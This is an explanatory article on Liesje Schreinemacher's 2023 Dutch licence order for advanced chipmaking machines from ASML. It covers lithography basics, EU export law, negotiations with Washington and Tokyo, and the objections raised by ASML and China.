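# Liesje Schreinemacher and the Dutch export controls on chipmaking equipment of 2023

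## Schreinemacher, ASML and the export rules before 2023

Liesje Schreinemacher, born in Rotterdam in 1983, is a Dutch politician and former lawyer. She belongs to the VVD (People's Party for Freedom and Democracy), the conservative-liberal party of then prime minister Mark Rutte. As Minister for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation, she announced in March 2023 that exporters of certain advanced chipmaking machines would need a licence, and in June she signed the order that created the requirement. ASML, which dominates the market for these machines, is based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven and had Chinese chipmakers among its customers. People still argue about how far the decision was the Netherlands' own and how it affected China's capacity to make chips for artificial intelligence.

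### From the Defence Ministry to foreign trade

Schreinemacher began her career as an adviser to politicians. From 2009 she worked for two members of the Dutch House of Representatives, Johan Remkes and Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, according to *Liesje Schreinemacher*, an official CV from the Benelux Union, where she has been Deputy Secretary-General since January 2026. When Hennis-Plasschaert became Minister of Defence in 2012, Schreinemacher went with her and stayed as political adviser until 2016. In The Parliament Magazine's *5 questions with... Liesje Schreinemacher*, she said she studied for a law degree in the evenings during that job, then took a junior position at a private firm that mostly represented the Dutch state in court. She worked there on construction and public procurement.

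She entered the European Parliament on 2 July 2019. The Parliament's official record, *Liesje Schreinemacher*, lists her as a member of the trade committee and of the delegation for relations with the United States throughout her time there. She also sat on the legal affairs committee, as a full member until January 2021 and then as a substitute. In 2021 she was her group's negotiator on the trade committee's opinion about the future of EU-US relations. She had some exposure to AI policy as a substitute on the special committee on artificial intelligence from September 2020 and as a member of the intergroup on AI and digital, an informal cross-party group. These roles are not evidence that AI was her reason for acting in 2023.

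Schreinemacher was minister from 10 January 2022 to 2 July 2024, except while she was on maternity leave from 4 December 2023 to 15 April 2024. Geoffrey van Leeuwen, a diplomat who had advised Rutte on foreign affairs and defence, held the office during those nineteen weeks and made the ministerial decisions on export licences.

### Lithography and ASML's position

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. ASML describes its machines as essentially projectors. Light shines through a mask, which carries the pattern at four times its final size, and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive surface. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, until copies cover the whole wafer and one layer is complete. A finished chip takes 100 or more of these layers, each printed on top of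 the last. Chipmakers use their newest machines for the finest layers and older ones for the coarse layers.

How fine a line the machine can print depends on a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the optics can collect and focus, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the rest of the process. To make smaller features, a chipmaker therefore needs shorter-wavelength light, optics with a larger numerical aperture, or a better process.

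The advantage of immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines is their larger aperture. They use light of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, the water allows an aperture of 1.35, whereas an aperture above 1 was impossible without it. Hofman (2023), in the company history *How immersion lithography saved Moore’s Law*, recounts that the industry had planned to move to 157-nanometre light in the early 2000s, until tests showed that the new lens material split the light badly enough to ruin the image. Water instead let chipmakers stay at 193 nanometres and keep their existing masks and materials.

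EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines, the next generation, use light of 13.5 nanometres, less than a fourteenth of the DUV wavelength. Dividing wavelength by aperture gives about 143 nanometres for immersion DUV and about 41 for the EUV machines with an aperture of 0.33 that chipmakers use in volume production. Actual features are much smaller because k₁ is well below 1. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives 38 nanometres for 193-nanometre light, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 13 nanometres for EUV, which it describes as out of reach for DUV.

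The short wavelength of EUV light makes the machines extremely difficult to build. To produce the light, a laser pulse flattens a falling droplet of molten tin and a stronger pulse then vaporises it, 50,000 times a second. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing the technology, and no other company sells it.

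A chipmaker without EUV can still make smaller features through multiple patterning, which splits a dense layer into several simpler, interlocking patterns and exposes them one after another. The first exposure might print every other line and the second fill the gaps. The method adds steps and therefore cost, and it puts heavy demands on overlay, which is how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern with the one beneath it. If the second set of lines lands a few nanometres off, the gaps are uneven and the chip may fail. According to Hofman's history, overlay replaced image sharpness as the critical parameter once chipmakers adopted the technique. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* lists avoiding multiple patterning among EUV's main benefits, since fewer steps leave less room for alignment errors to build up.

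The method has made some very advanced chips. *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, notes that TSMC of Taiwan and Intel of the United States both made "7 nm" products without EUV. The figure is a label for a generation of chips and does not measure any one feature. Production took longer, and the yield, the share of working chips on a wafer, was probably lower. So a country that cannot buy EUV machines can still make chips at that level, but the process is harder and costs more. This is why immersion DUV machines became the next subject of dispute.

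ASML's dominance of the EUV and DUV markets gives a state the size of the Netherlands such leverage. In *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, published in December 2022, the China researchers van der Lugt and van der Putten (2022) put ASML's share at 100 per cent for EUV and 95 per cent for advanced DUV machines, with Nikon of Japan holding the other 5 per cent. A government that can refuse ASML a licence can therefore stop a buyer from getting EUV machines by itself. It can come close to doing the same for immersion DUV, but a buyer might still turn to Nikon, so Japan's policy also matters.

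Using this leverage would cost ASML sales. The company sold €5.4 billion worth of DUV machines in 2020, almost €4 billion of it in the advanced types, and van der Lugt and van der Putten argue that this income pays for research into the next generation. They put China's share of ASML's sales at 34 per cent in the first quarter of 2022, whereas BNN Bloomberg's *ASML sales forecast beat estimates amid strong chip demand* gives 15 per cent of revenue for the whole of 2021. The annual figure is the better guide to how much ASML depended on China, since a few large deliveries can distort a quarterly figure.

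### Who decides on a Dutch export

The European Union and its member states share control over exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets the common rules. Its Annex I lists dual-use items, and an exporter anywhere in the EU needs a licence to send a listed item outside the Union. The authority of the member state where the exporter is established issues the licence, so ASML applies to the Dutch government. A Dutch licence is valid throughout the EU's customs territory. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end-user or consignee, normally for up to two years. When deciding on an application, the national authority has to weigh its international commitments, any sanctions, national foreign and security policy, and the intended use of the goods, including the risk that they end up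 with someone else.

This power belonged to Schreinemacher as Minister for Foreign Trade. In a letter of 1 December 2022 to the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), published in its arms export policy series *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), she wrote that the minister is responsible for export control of military and dual-use goods, and that licensing decisions are made nationally within a European legal framework. Officials assess each application before export, considering what the product is and can do, who will use it and in which country. They draw on public and confidential material, including reports from the civil and military intelligence services.

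Chip technology was subject to an additional test. Schreinemacher wrote that the ordinary framework did not adequately account for semiconductors, which are used in everything from refrigerators to weapons and so are inherently dual-use. The cabinet had therefore adopted a supplementary framework on 18 December 2020, more than a year before she took office and almost two years before the American rules of October 2022. Its aims were to keep Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable uses such as military deployment, to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

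Machines that are not on the EU's common control list, Annex I, are usually added through international agreement. The EU amends the annex in line with what its member states have accepted in the export control regimes. For most dual-use technology, the relevant regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agrees which arms and dual-use goods to control. The Arms Control Association counts 42 participants, including Russia. According to the WTO, they decide by consensus and their decisions are politically binding, but each government applies the controls at its own discretion. The Arrangement also describes itself as not directed against any state or group of states. Because a single participant can keep an item off the Wassenaar list, this route was unpromising for new technology controls after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

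Article 9 of the EU regulation allows a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, to require a licence for an item that is not in Annex I or to prohibit its export. The member state must notify the European Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons, but it does not need their consent. Schreinemacher used this power for the June order.

Such a list binds exporters only in the country that adopts it, so a company could try to ship the same goods from a neighbouring one. Article 10 partly prevents this. Once the Commission has published a national list, an exporter in another member state also needs a licence for the items on it, but only if the authorities there have informed the exporter that the goods are or may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. This mechanism was untested when Schreinemacher took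 office, as the Commission published its first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023). Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) covers a new edition from July 2026.

### The position at the end of 2022

By then ASML had been unable to sell EUV machines to China for more than three years. Van der Lugt and van der Putten write that American officials lobbied the Dutch government over these exports in 2018 and 2019, arguing that the most advanced chips could be used in highly advanced weapons. In July 2019 White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with Rutte, who then agreed to stop the exports. Van der Lugt and van der Putten call the result a ban, but a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*, is closer to how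 the licensing system works. It says the Dutch government has denied ASML permission to ship the machines since 2019, following a pressure campaign by the Trump administration.

ASML could still sell its older DUV machines to China, and it sold €2 billion worth in 2021. Chinese demand for them had risen once EUV machines were unavailable.

On 7 October 2022 the United States went much further on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the announcement from the US Commerce Department's export control office, set out restrictions on advanced computing chips, on supercomputers and on the means of making advanced chips in China. For factories, the rules used thresholds. A supplier under US jurisdiction needed a licence to send items to a Chinese plant that made any of the following:

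- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

The licensing office would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned plants and would decide case by case for plants owned by multinationals. From 12 October, "US persons" (citizens and residents) also needed a licence to support production at such plants. The bureau justified the rules by citing China's use of advanced chips in weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, and one of its officials referred to China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030.

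In its quarterly results of 19 October, ASML (2022) stated that the new restrictions "do not amend the rules governing lithography equipment" that it shipped from the Netherlands, and that it expected limited direct impact on its 2023 shipments. Reuters later reported a company estimate that the rules could affect about 5 per cent of group sales.

The reason is the reach of American law, which covers American companies, US persons, and foreign products with enough American content. The de minimis rule governs these foreign products, and van der Lugt and van der Putten put its threshold for high-tech goods bound for China at 25 per cent of the value. ASML's EUV machines fell below it. Washington would have had to lower the threshold to claim authority over them, and the two researchers warned that a lower one might also cover the advanced DUV machines.

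Schreinemacher gave the House a similar account in her letter of 1 December, writing that the measures affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and American staff. She mentioned AI only once in the letter, in a parenthesis about what the American rules cover. She wrote that her government's aim in the talks with Washington was to clear up uncertainty for Dutch companies and limit unforeseen effects on fair competition. She declined to disclose what other countries had said in confidence.

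A Chinese factory that made chips advanced enough to fall under the American rules could therefore lose its American suppliers and engineers but still order an immersion DUV machine from ASML in Veldhoven. US trade officials said at the time that they expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce similar rules soon.

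## Her security case and the licence order of June 2023

In November 2022 Schreinemacher told the newspaper NRC that she could imagine looking at the chip market "with a more critical eye", according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat on China chip export*. Less than four months later she announced the new controls, which she based on the framework for chip exports that the cabinet had adopted in 2020.

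### Three goals

Her letter to the Tweede Kamer of 8 March 2023 gives the framework's goals as:

- preventing Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable end use, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
- preventing undesirable strategic dependence in the long term
- keeping Dutch technological leadership

Officials judge each licence application by the risk it poses to these goals.

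The wording had changed slightly since her letter to the Tweede Kamer of 1 December 2022. In the December letter, the dependence goal did not include "in the long term", and the leadership goal also covered "Western standards". The starting point was "national security", which became "(inter)national security" in March. Schreinemacher did not explain the changes, but the addition of "in the long term" may go back to a committee debate in the Tweede Kamer on 21 December. Alexander Hammelburg, an MP for the liberal party D66, said there that the framework lacked an analysis of whether a country like China could threaten Dutch security in five, ten or twenty years, and he asked for a fourth goal. Schreinemacher thought the existing three already covered the future, but she promised to look at the question again with the ministers of foreign affairs and defence. The March letter still has only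 three goals.

### The argument of the March letter

Schreinemacher based her case on the strategic importance of chips for future military and civilian uses, and on the Netherlands' important role in making the machines that produce them. She wrote that as chipmaking advances, the effect of an export on security can change, even if the machine is not yet on any control list. The cabinet had therefore concluded that it needed to control more equipment, including the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition machines, which add thin layers of material to a wafer. This equipment plays a crucial role in making advanced chips when combined with other advanced technology from abroad.

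She had made the point about changing technology more plainly in the December debate. She said that a chipmaker can combine a technology with certain others to make high-end chips, even if people might once have thought it could only make ordinary household ones.

In the rest of the letter, Schreinemacher said she preferred to impose the controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because controls work best when many countries apply them. She planned to submit proposals there but thought agreement unlikely, because Russia could block them. She would therefore also set up a national list. Other EU states could copy it, but she doubted that many would, since few countries have this kind of equipment. The cabinet had chosen the items as precisely as possible, or "surgically", to avoid disrupting supply chains needlessly.

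This explains well why she used a national list. It does less to show that the machines needed controlling at all. The case for controlling them depends on the link between advanced chips and weapons, and the letter does not name a weapon or a worrying buyer.

In the December debate, Marieke Koekkoek, an MP for the pro-European party Volt, had questioned the use of controlling DUV machines. She argued that most military applications use old chip technology that China has already mastered, while AI and cloud computing need EUV. This distinction was too sharp, because TSMC and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had both made 7 nm chips without EUV. But the one concrete military case in the debate supported her point about weapons. MPs were alarmed by reports of Dutch chips in Iranian drones that Russia was using in Ukraine. Schreinemacher replied that these were ordinary chips of the kind found in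 a microwave, and that controlling such chips would stop almost all chip exports.

Her case is therefore mainly about weapons that countries might build later, and the public documents contain little evidence for judging it. That December, in written questions recorded by the Tweede Kamer, MPs asked how export limits would affect China's technological development and military power. She referred them to the principles in her letter and gave no estimate. But MPs also received a confidential annex and confidential briefings, so the government may have had stronger evidence than it published.

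### What the order requires

Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June 2023. The government gazette, the Staatscourant, published it a week later as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on 1 September. The main rule, in Article 2, is that nobody may export the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. "Export" means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory. ASML could therefore still send a listed machine to Germany without a licence, but it needed one for both Taiwan and China.

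The exporter applies to the head of Dutch Customs for a licence and has to name the destination, recipient and end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a statement about the end use. The minister can attach conditions to the licence, mainly to make sure that the goods reach the stated destination and that the buyer uses them as stated.

Under Article 5, the minister can revoke a licence if:

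- the exporter obtained it with incorrect or incomplete information
- the exporter has not kept to its conditions or restrictions
- national foreign and security policy gives reason to do so

An exporter that has done nothing wrong can thus lose a licence because the government's view of the risk has changed. ASML reported in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the government had partly withdrawn one of its licences.

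The order does not set out when the minister should grant or refuse a licence. Companies can check whether a machine is on the list, but the minister decides case by case whether they may sell it to a particular customer.

The annex covers these items:

- EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep particles off an EUV mask, and the equipment for making them
- lithography machines that meet certain limits on wavelength, resolution and overlay
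- equipment for atomic layer deposition of "work function" metals, which set the voltage at which a transistor switches on
- equipment for epitaxy, the growth of crystal layers, using silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or lower, with several chambers that protect the wafer between steps
- plasma equipment that fills gaps of less than 25 nanometres between metal lines with a low-k insulator, a material that reduces electrical interference, without leaving voids
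- software specially designed for this equipment, and technology necessary to develop, produce or use it

The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and 20 a year after that. It estimated a one-off cost to companies of €188,000 to €334,000 and a yearly cost of €20,000 to €54,000. These estimates cover only administration, not the sales a company would lose if the minister refused a licence. On the day the order was published, ASML wrote in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) that it did not expect a material effect on its financial outlook for 2023 or its longer-term scenarios.

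### Which ASML machines need a licence

A machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres has to meet two conditions to fall under the order. It must be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, and its overlay must be 1.50 nanometres or less. For the first condition, the order uses the Rayleigh criterion with k₁ fixed at 0.25. ASML's immersion machines have an aperture of 1.35, so:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

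The immersion machines all fall well below the order's 45-nanometre limit and are therefore controlled. A DUV machine without water cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, and at 1 the formula gives 48 nanometres, so the order does not cover these older machines. The EU's common list has the same limit but uses a higher k₁, 0.35, which gives 50 nanometres for an immersion machine and so leaves it uncontrolled.

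All of ASML's immersion machines have the same resolution, so whether one needs a licence depends on its overlay. The order uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which measures how well a machine aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. According to Raaijmakers in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, ASML tests this by printing 49 marks in one exposure field, doing the same for the next layer, and using a sensor to compare the positions of the two sets.

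The figures below for the two older models come from ASML's product pages, *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* and *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*. The figure for the NXT:2000i comes from Bits&Chips, and the one for the NXT:2100i comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China*.

| Machine | Overlay in nanometres | Dutch licence needed from September 2023 |
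|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 or less | No |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 or less | No |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 | Yes |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 | Yes |

The NXT:1980Di falls outside the order by a tenth of a nanometre. It might be covered if a different ASML figure were used, since ASML (2015) reported an overlay of 1.2 nanometres when it launched the machine. Probably 1.2 was a demonstration result and 1.6 is the value that ASML specifies for customers. The order refers to a "maximum" overlay value, which fits the specification better. ASML read it that way, stating in June that only the NXT:2000i and later immersion machines needed a Dutch licence.

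This was also the line ASML had expected. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* of 8 March 2023, the company wrote that it had no exact definition of "most advanced" but took it to mean the NXT:2000i and its successors. The order therefore follows an existing division in ASML's product range.

That made the controls narrow and predictable, but it is less clear why the security risk should begin at the same threshold. The NXT:1980Di and the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i both have a specified resolution of 38 nanometres, and ASML advertises the NXT:1980Di for multiple patterning and for "advanced nodes", meaning recent generations of chips. The NXT:2000i has better overlay, which makes multiple patterning more accurate and the machine more useful for advanced chips, but this is a difference of degree. Schreinemacher did not publish her reasons for setting the overlay threshold at 1.50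 nanometres. The government extended the licence requirement to the NXT:1980i in September 2024, after she had left office.

### Questions from Parliament

Derk Jan Eppink, an MP for the right-wing party JA21, sent Schreinemacher ten questions about the March letter. Her answers of 11 April appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2023).

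Eppink first asked why she had not named China. She answered that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral, meaning that the rules name no target country and officials judge each export on its own facts. She used the same term ten days later in a letter to the Tweede Kamer about a newspaper report that China had warned the Dutch cabinet. Country-neutral rules can still lead to very different results for different countries, because officials consider the destination of each export. Determining how neutral the policy is in practice would require comparing the licences that the government grants and refuses.

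Schreinemacher said that officials check whether machines might reach China through other countries or intermediaries, and can refuse a licence if they have reasonable doubts. She added that a buyer cannot simply install such a machine somewhere else, because it is large and complex, the site has to meet technical requirements, and staff from the Netherlands are always involved in installing it and getting it to work, for which they also need export licences. Her answer is convincing about secret resale, but less reassuring about a customer who keeps the machine where it is and later uses it to make different chips.

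Eppink also thought that a clear dividing line would be better than case-by-case decisions, which might create grey areas. Schreinemacher replied that the risk is not the same for every transaction with the same country. That is a reasonable argument against a blanket ban, since a foreign-owned factory in China may pose a different risk from a Chinese-owned one. But case-by-case decisions leave companies uncertain. Mustafa Amhaouch, an MP for the Christian Democrats, had complained in the December debate that companies do not know where they stand if the government keeps reassessing everything because technology is changing. Schreinemacher had agreed that the government should give them as much clarity as possible.

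Schreinemacher told Eppink that the order would have no end date, but that a minister could withdraw it once it was no longer necessary. She also left open the possibility of controlling more common technology if its export turned out to harm security. When he suggested a group of chip-machine producers modelled on the oil cartel OPEC, she pointed to the Wassenaar Arrangement as an existing forum, even though she had written a month earlier that agreement there was unlikely.

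When the order came out, Schreinemacher said she had acted "on national security grounds" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). She said the aim was to address the most important vulnerabilities without disrupting chip production unnecessarily.

### Security or economics?

Preventing military end use is a security goal, but keeping technological leadership and avoiding dependence could equally be part of an industrial strategy, and Schreinemacher openly discussed them alongside trade. At Question Time (*Vragenuur*) in the Tweede Kamer on 22 November 2022, she said that Dutch economic interests should count as well as national security. She worried that if the EU negotiated with Washington as a bloc, it might give away DUV technology. In the December debate she said that security interests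 always outweigh economic ones. The two statements are compatible if economic interests count but security takes priority when they conflict.

One can also make a security case for both goals. A country that relies on a rival for chips is vulnerable if the rival cuts off supply. Schreinemacher raised a similar concern about raw materials at Question Time, saying that 90 per cent of them came from or through China. Leadership matters to security because the Netherlands can decide who gets the best machines only while a Dutch company makes them. If a Chinese company caught up, Dutch licences would no longer prevent military end use. Schreinemacher did not set out this reasoning in full, but she said in December that the government should watch whether other countries were trying to gain a monopoly.

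The distinction matters because Schreinemacher's legal basis was public security, one of the two grounds in Article 9 of the EU regulation. The order's explanatory note concentrates on advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It then briefly mentions "other, significant" long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies, without specifying them. It does not list the three goals.

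In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* of 24 October 2023, Koekkoek suggested that new American export rules served economic interests. Schreinemacher disagreed, saying that the rules would breach WTO law if they did. By that standard, a wish to keep ASML ahead of its competitors could justify the Dutch controls only if that lead served security.

### What she said about AI

The March letter and the June order do not mention AI. The December letter does so only when describing the American rules. In the December debate, Koekkoek argued that AI required EUV machines, but Schreinemacher did not take up the point. She replied that the Netherlands weighed its own interests, with security first, and then talked about cooperation with other countries.

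Others in the Dutch debate linked advanced chips to AI. HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, wrote in a position paper that these chips are essential for technologies that will shape future warfare and the future economy, including AI, quantum computing and big data. In the documents that justify the controls, Schreinemacher's stated concern is weapons, and she does not present limiting China's AI development as an aim. Her phrase "advanced military applications" could include military AI, however, and she may have discussed it with MPs in confidence.

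## Washington's part in the decision, and the objections of ASML and China

American officials pressed for limits on Dutch DUV machines well before Schreinemacher announced any. She maintained that the Netherlands shared some of their concerns but made its own judgement. Chinese officials blamed American coercion, while ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, questioned whether American companies were bearing their share of the cost. The governments negotiated in confidence, so the public evidence is mainly ministers' statements, press reports based on unnamed officials, and the rules themselves.

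### What Washington wanted

In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that the United States wanted ASML to stop selling DUV machines to China. Laurens Dassen, an MP for Volt, asked Schreinemacher whether the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, had asked her on 1 June for such a ban. In her reply of 8 November, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen* (2022), she said the conversation was confidential and neither confirmed nor denied the request. She accepted that there could be economic reasons behind the proposed ban.

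Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of US export controls, explained the American reasoning at a Washington think tank on 27 October, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said that stopping an American company from shipping something widely available elsewhere would do nothing about the security threat. Washington had therefore told its allies it was "expecting them to cover likewise". The allies had wanted the United States to put "skin in the game", and he called the October rules a down payment. No foreign company yet made the 11 or so types of machine on the American list, so he thought there was time to reach a deal before one did.

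*Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how Dutch and Japanese companies could have undermined the American controls. They had seen little profit in competing in the types of equipment that American companies dominated. Once the American companies had to stop selling to advanced Chinese factories, a Dutch or Japanese company could have had those customers to itself, which might have justified the cost of developing a substitute. CSIS estimates that China would have needed decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The shorter figure seems optimistic for machines that nobody outside the United States was making, but Dutch and Japanese companies did have an incentive to develop them.

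Washington also wanted to limit exports of lithography machines, but Dutch and Japanese companies made almost all of them, so it could not do this by restricting American exporters.

Estevez insisted that the American measures were purely about national security. But he also said that American toolmakers wanted allied controls so that they could compete on fair terms, and that he intended to deliver those controls. Both security and commerce gave Washington reason to ask for them, so one cannot tell from the request alone how much each mattered.

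### From "one-to-one" to the March letter

Schreinemacher told NRC in November 2022 that "the Netherlands will not copy the American measures one-to-one," in the translation used by The Japan Times. She said the government made its own assessment, in consultation with partners such as Japan and the United States. According to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat*, she also indicated that the Netherlands would probably introduce some controls of its own.

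A few days later, at Question Time in the Tweede Kamer, Koekkoek asked whether it was wise to take a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher replied that she saw any restriction as a new Dutch assessment of national security. She said EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list through an agreement among many countries, not a bilateral deal with Washington. The listing explains why ASML needed a licence for EUV machines, but not why the Dutch government, which was free to grant one for China, refused after American lobbying.

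In January 2023, two days before Rutte was due to meet President Biden, Schreinemacher spoke on the television programme *Buitenhof*. Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* (2023) quotes her as saying that the October rules had changed the playing field after long talks with the Americans. She argued that nobody could say that after two years of pressure "now we have to sign on the dotted line", and added, "And we won't." She also called American worries justified, saying that Asia made 80 per cent of advanced chips and that these might end up in military equipment or be used against the Netherlands. She was also consulting Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and France, partly to ensure that other countries would control the same technology.

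Less than two weeks later, on 27 January, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting some exports of advanced chipmaking machines to China. *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson 2023) attributed this to people familiar with the agreement, one of whom said that it included at least some limits on DUV machines. The governments did not announce it, and CSIS thought this was probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", because details remained open. ASML (2023) said on 28 January that it understood governments had taken "steps" towards an agreement covering advanced lithography and other tools.

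The agreement with Washington is consistent with Schreinemacher's statement on *Buitenhof*. She had refused to accept the American rules as they stood, but she could still negotiate a narrower set. However, the agreement came before the Dutch announcement of 8 March, and she acknowledged the talks in her letter that day. In the letter, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), she first based her case on advances in chip technology, then wrote that talks with international partners also showed that some specific national controls were necessary. She did not name the partners or describe their arguments.

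The Dutch framework for chip exports dates from 2020, which supports Schreinemacher's claim that the Netherlands had its own reasons. But the government had the framework for more than two years without requiring a licence for DUV machines, and American pressure probably explains much of why it acted on them in early 2023. The published lists are better evidence than this timing of how far the Americans determined the content of the controls.

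### The Dutch, Japanese and American lists

Japan published its proposed controls on 31 March 2023, three weeks after the March letter. In *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), published by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the minister said that he had exchanged opinions with the Americans and the Dutch. Like Schreinemacher, he said that his government was introducing the measures it considered necessary and had no particular country in mind. He added that the Japanese measure was not meant to follow the American one and differed in content.

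Japan's list covers 23 types of equipment. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023) called it broader than expected and reported that it would affect about ten companies, including Tokyo Electron. According to CSIS, the ministry issued the final rules on 23 May.

The United States revised its own list that October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The three sets of rules compare as follows:

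| | Netherlands | Japan | United States, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 September 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 17 November 2023 |
| Destinations | All outside the EU | All, with easier licensing for some countries | China, Macau and other countries under arms embargoes |
| Equipment | Lithography, some deposition and epitaxy, EUV pellicles | Lithography, deposition, etching, annealing, cleaning, testing | Everything on the Dutch list, plus etching, annealing, cleaning, EUV mask inspection and many more deposition tools |
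| Licence decisions | Case by case | Depends on the risk of military use | Usually refusal, with exceptions |

The Dutch list is by far the shortest, partly because the Netherlands makes fewer kinds of chipmaking equipment. The American rules cover ordinary equipment if it is going to a factory that makes advanced chips, while the Dutch order of June covers only the items in its annex.

The American list of October 2023 has an entry for every kind of equipment on the Dutch list, in places with nearly the same wording, and uses the same overlay limit of 1.50 nanometres for lithography machines. Only one of the Dutch equipment entries, for depositing work function metals, has a clear predecessor in the American list of October 2022. The United States added the others after the Netherlands had published its order. Dutch and American officials had probably worked out the technical limits together,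 as Schreinemacher's description of an assessment made "in consultation" suggests, rather than the Dutch deciding alone or copying the Americans.

### How the American rule reached older ASML machines

CSIS had predicted in early 2023 that the agreement would cover all immersion DUV machines. The June order covered fewer, because its overlay limit left out the NXT:1980Di. In October the United States extended its own law to cover that machine.

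It did so by changing the de minimis rule, which had exempted ASML's machines because they contained too little American content. The new rule sets the threshold at zero for lithography machines that meet the resolution limit and have an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.4 nanometres, so any amount of controlled American content is enough to bring them under US control. The NXT:1980Di, with a specified overlay of 1.6 nanometres, falls within the range, while the NXT:1965Ci, at 2.5, appears to fall just outside it.

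The zero threshold applies only if the machine is for developing or producing advanced chips, as the American rules define them. ASML could therefore still sell an NXT:1980Di without an American licence to a Chinese factory making older kinds of chips. ASML described the effect as a restriction on some immersion machines for "a limited number of advanced production facilities".

The rule also exempts machines that the exporting country controls itself. If the Netherlands added the NXT:1980Di to its list, the zero threshold would no longer apply to exports from there. The Dutch government could thus regain the decision over those exports, but only by introducing a control it had chosen to leave out in June. It eventually did so in 2024.

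The American rule is some of the best evidence on both sides of the argument. Washington would not have needed it if the Dutch had already adopted everything the Americans wanted, so the June order did not simply enact American policy. But the rule also shows how little a narrower Dutch list could protect, because the United States could legally control the remaining machines itself. The Dutch government must have known this when it negotiated.

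Washington made concessions too. The same rule lifted the restrictions on American citizens and residents working for companies based in closely allied countries, because those countries had their own controls or might introduce them. Companies such as ASML could then employ Americans with less legal risk.

### ASML's objections

Wennink made his case in an interview with NRC in December 2022, about a week after a report that the Dutch government had agreed to join the American controls. "Maybe they think we should come across the table, but ASML has already sacrificed," he said, according to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022). He was referring to the EUV machines that ASML could not sell to China. He said China accounted for 15 per cent of ASML's sales, compared with 25 and sometimes more than 30 per cent at American equipment makers.

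He also argued that American companies had gained from the EUV restrictions. Van Gerven explains in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness of US export controls into question* that without ASML's EUV machines, SMIC had to rely more on multiple patterning. This increased demand for American machines, because each additional exposure requires more steps to deposit and etch away material, and American companies are the main suppliers of advanced machines for those steps.

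This account is convincing for 2019 to 2022, but the American rules of October 2022 had changed the situation by the time Wennink gave the interview. American toolmakers now needed licences to supply advanced Chinese factories and expected to lose billions of dollars in sales, while ASML expected a smaller effect. Wennink also complained that American chipmakers could sell their most advanced chips to Chinese customers. The October rules had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips too, though American companies could still sell many others.

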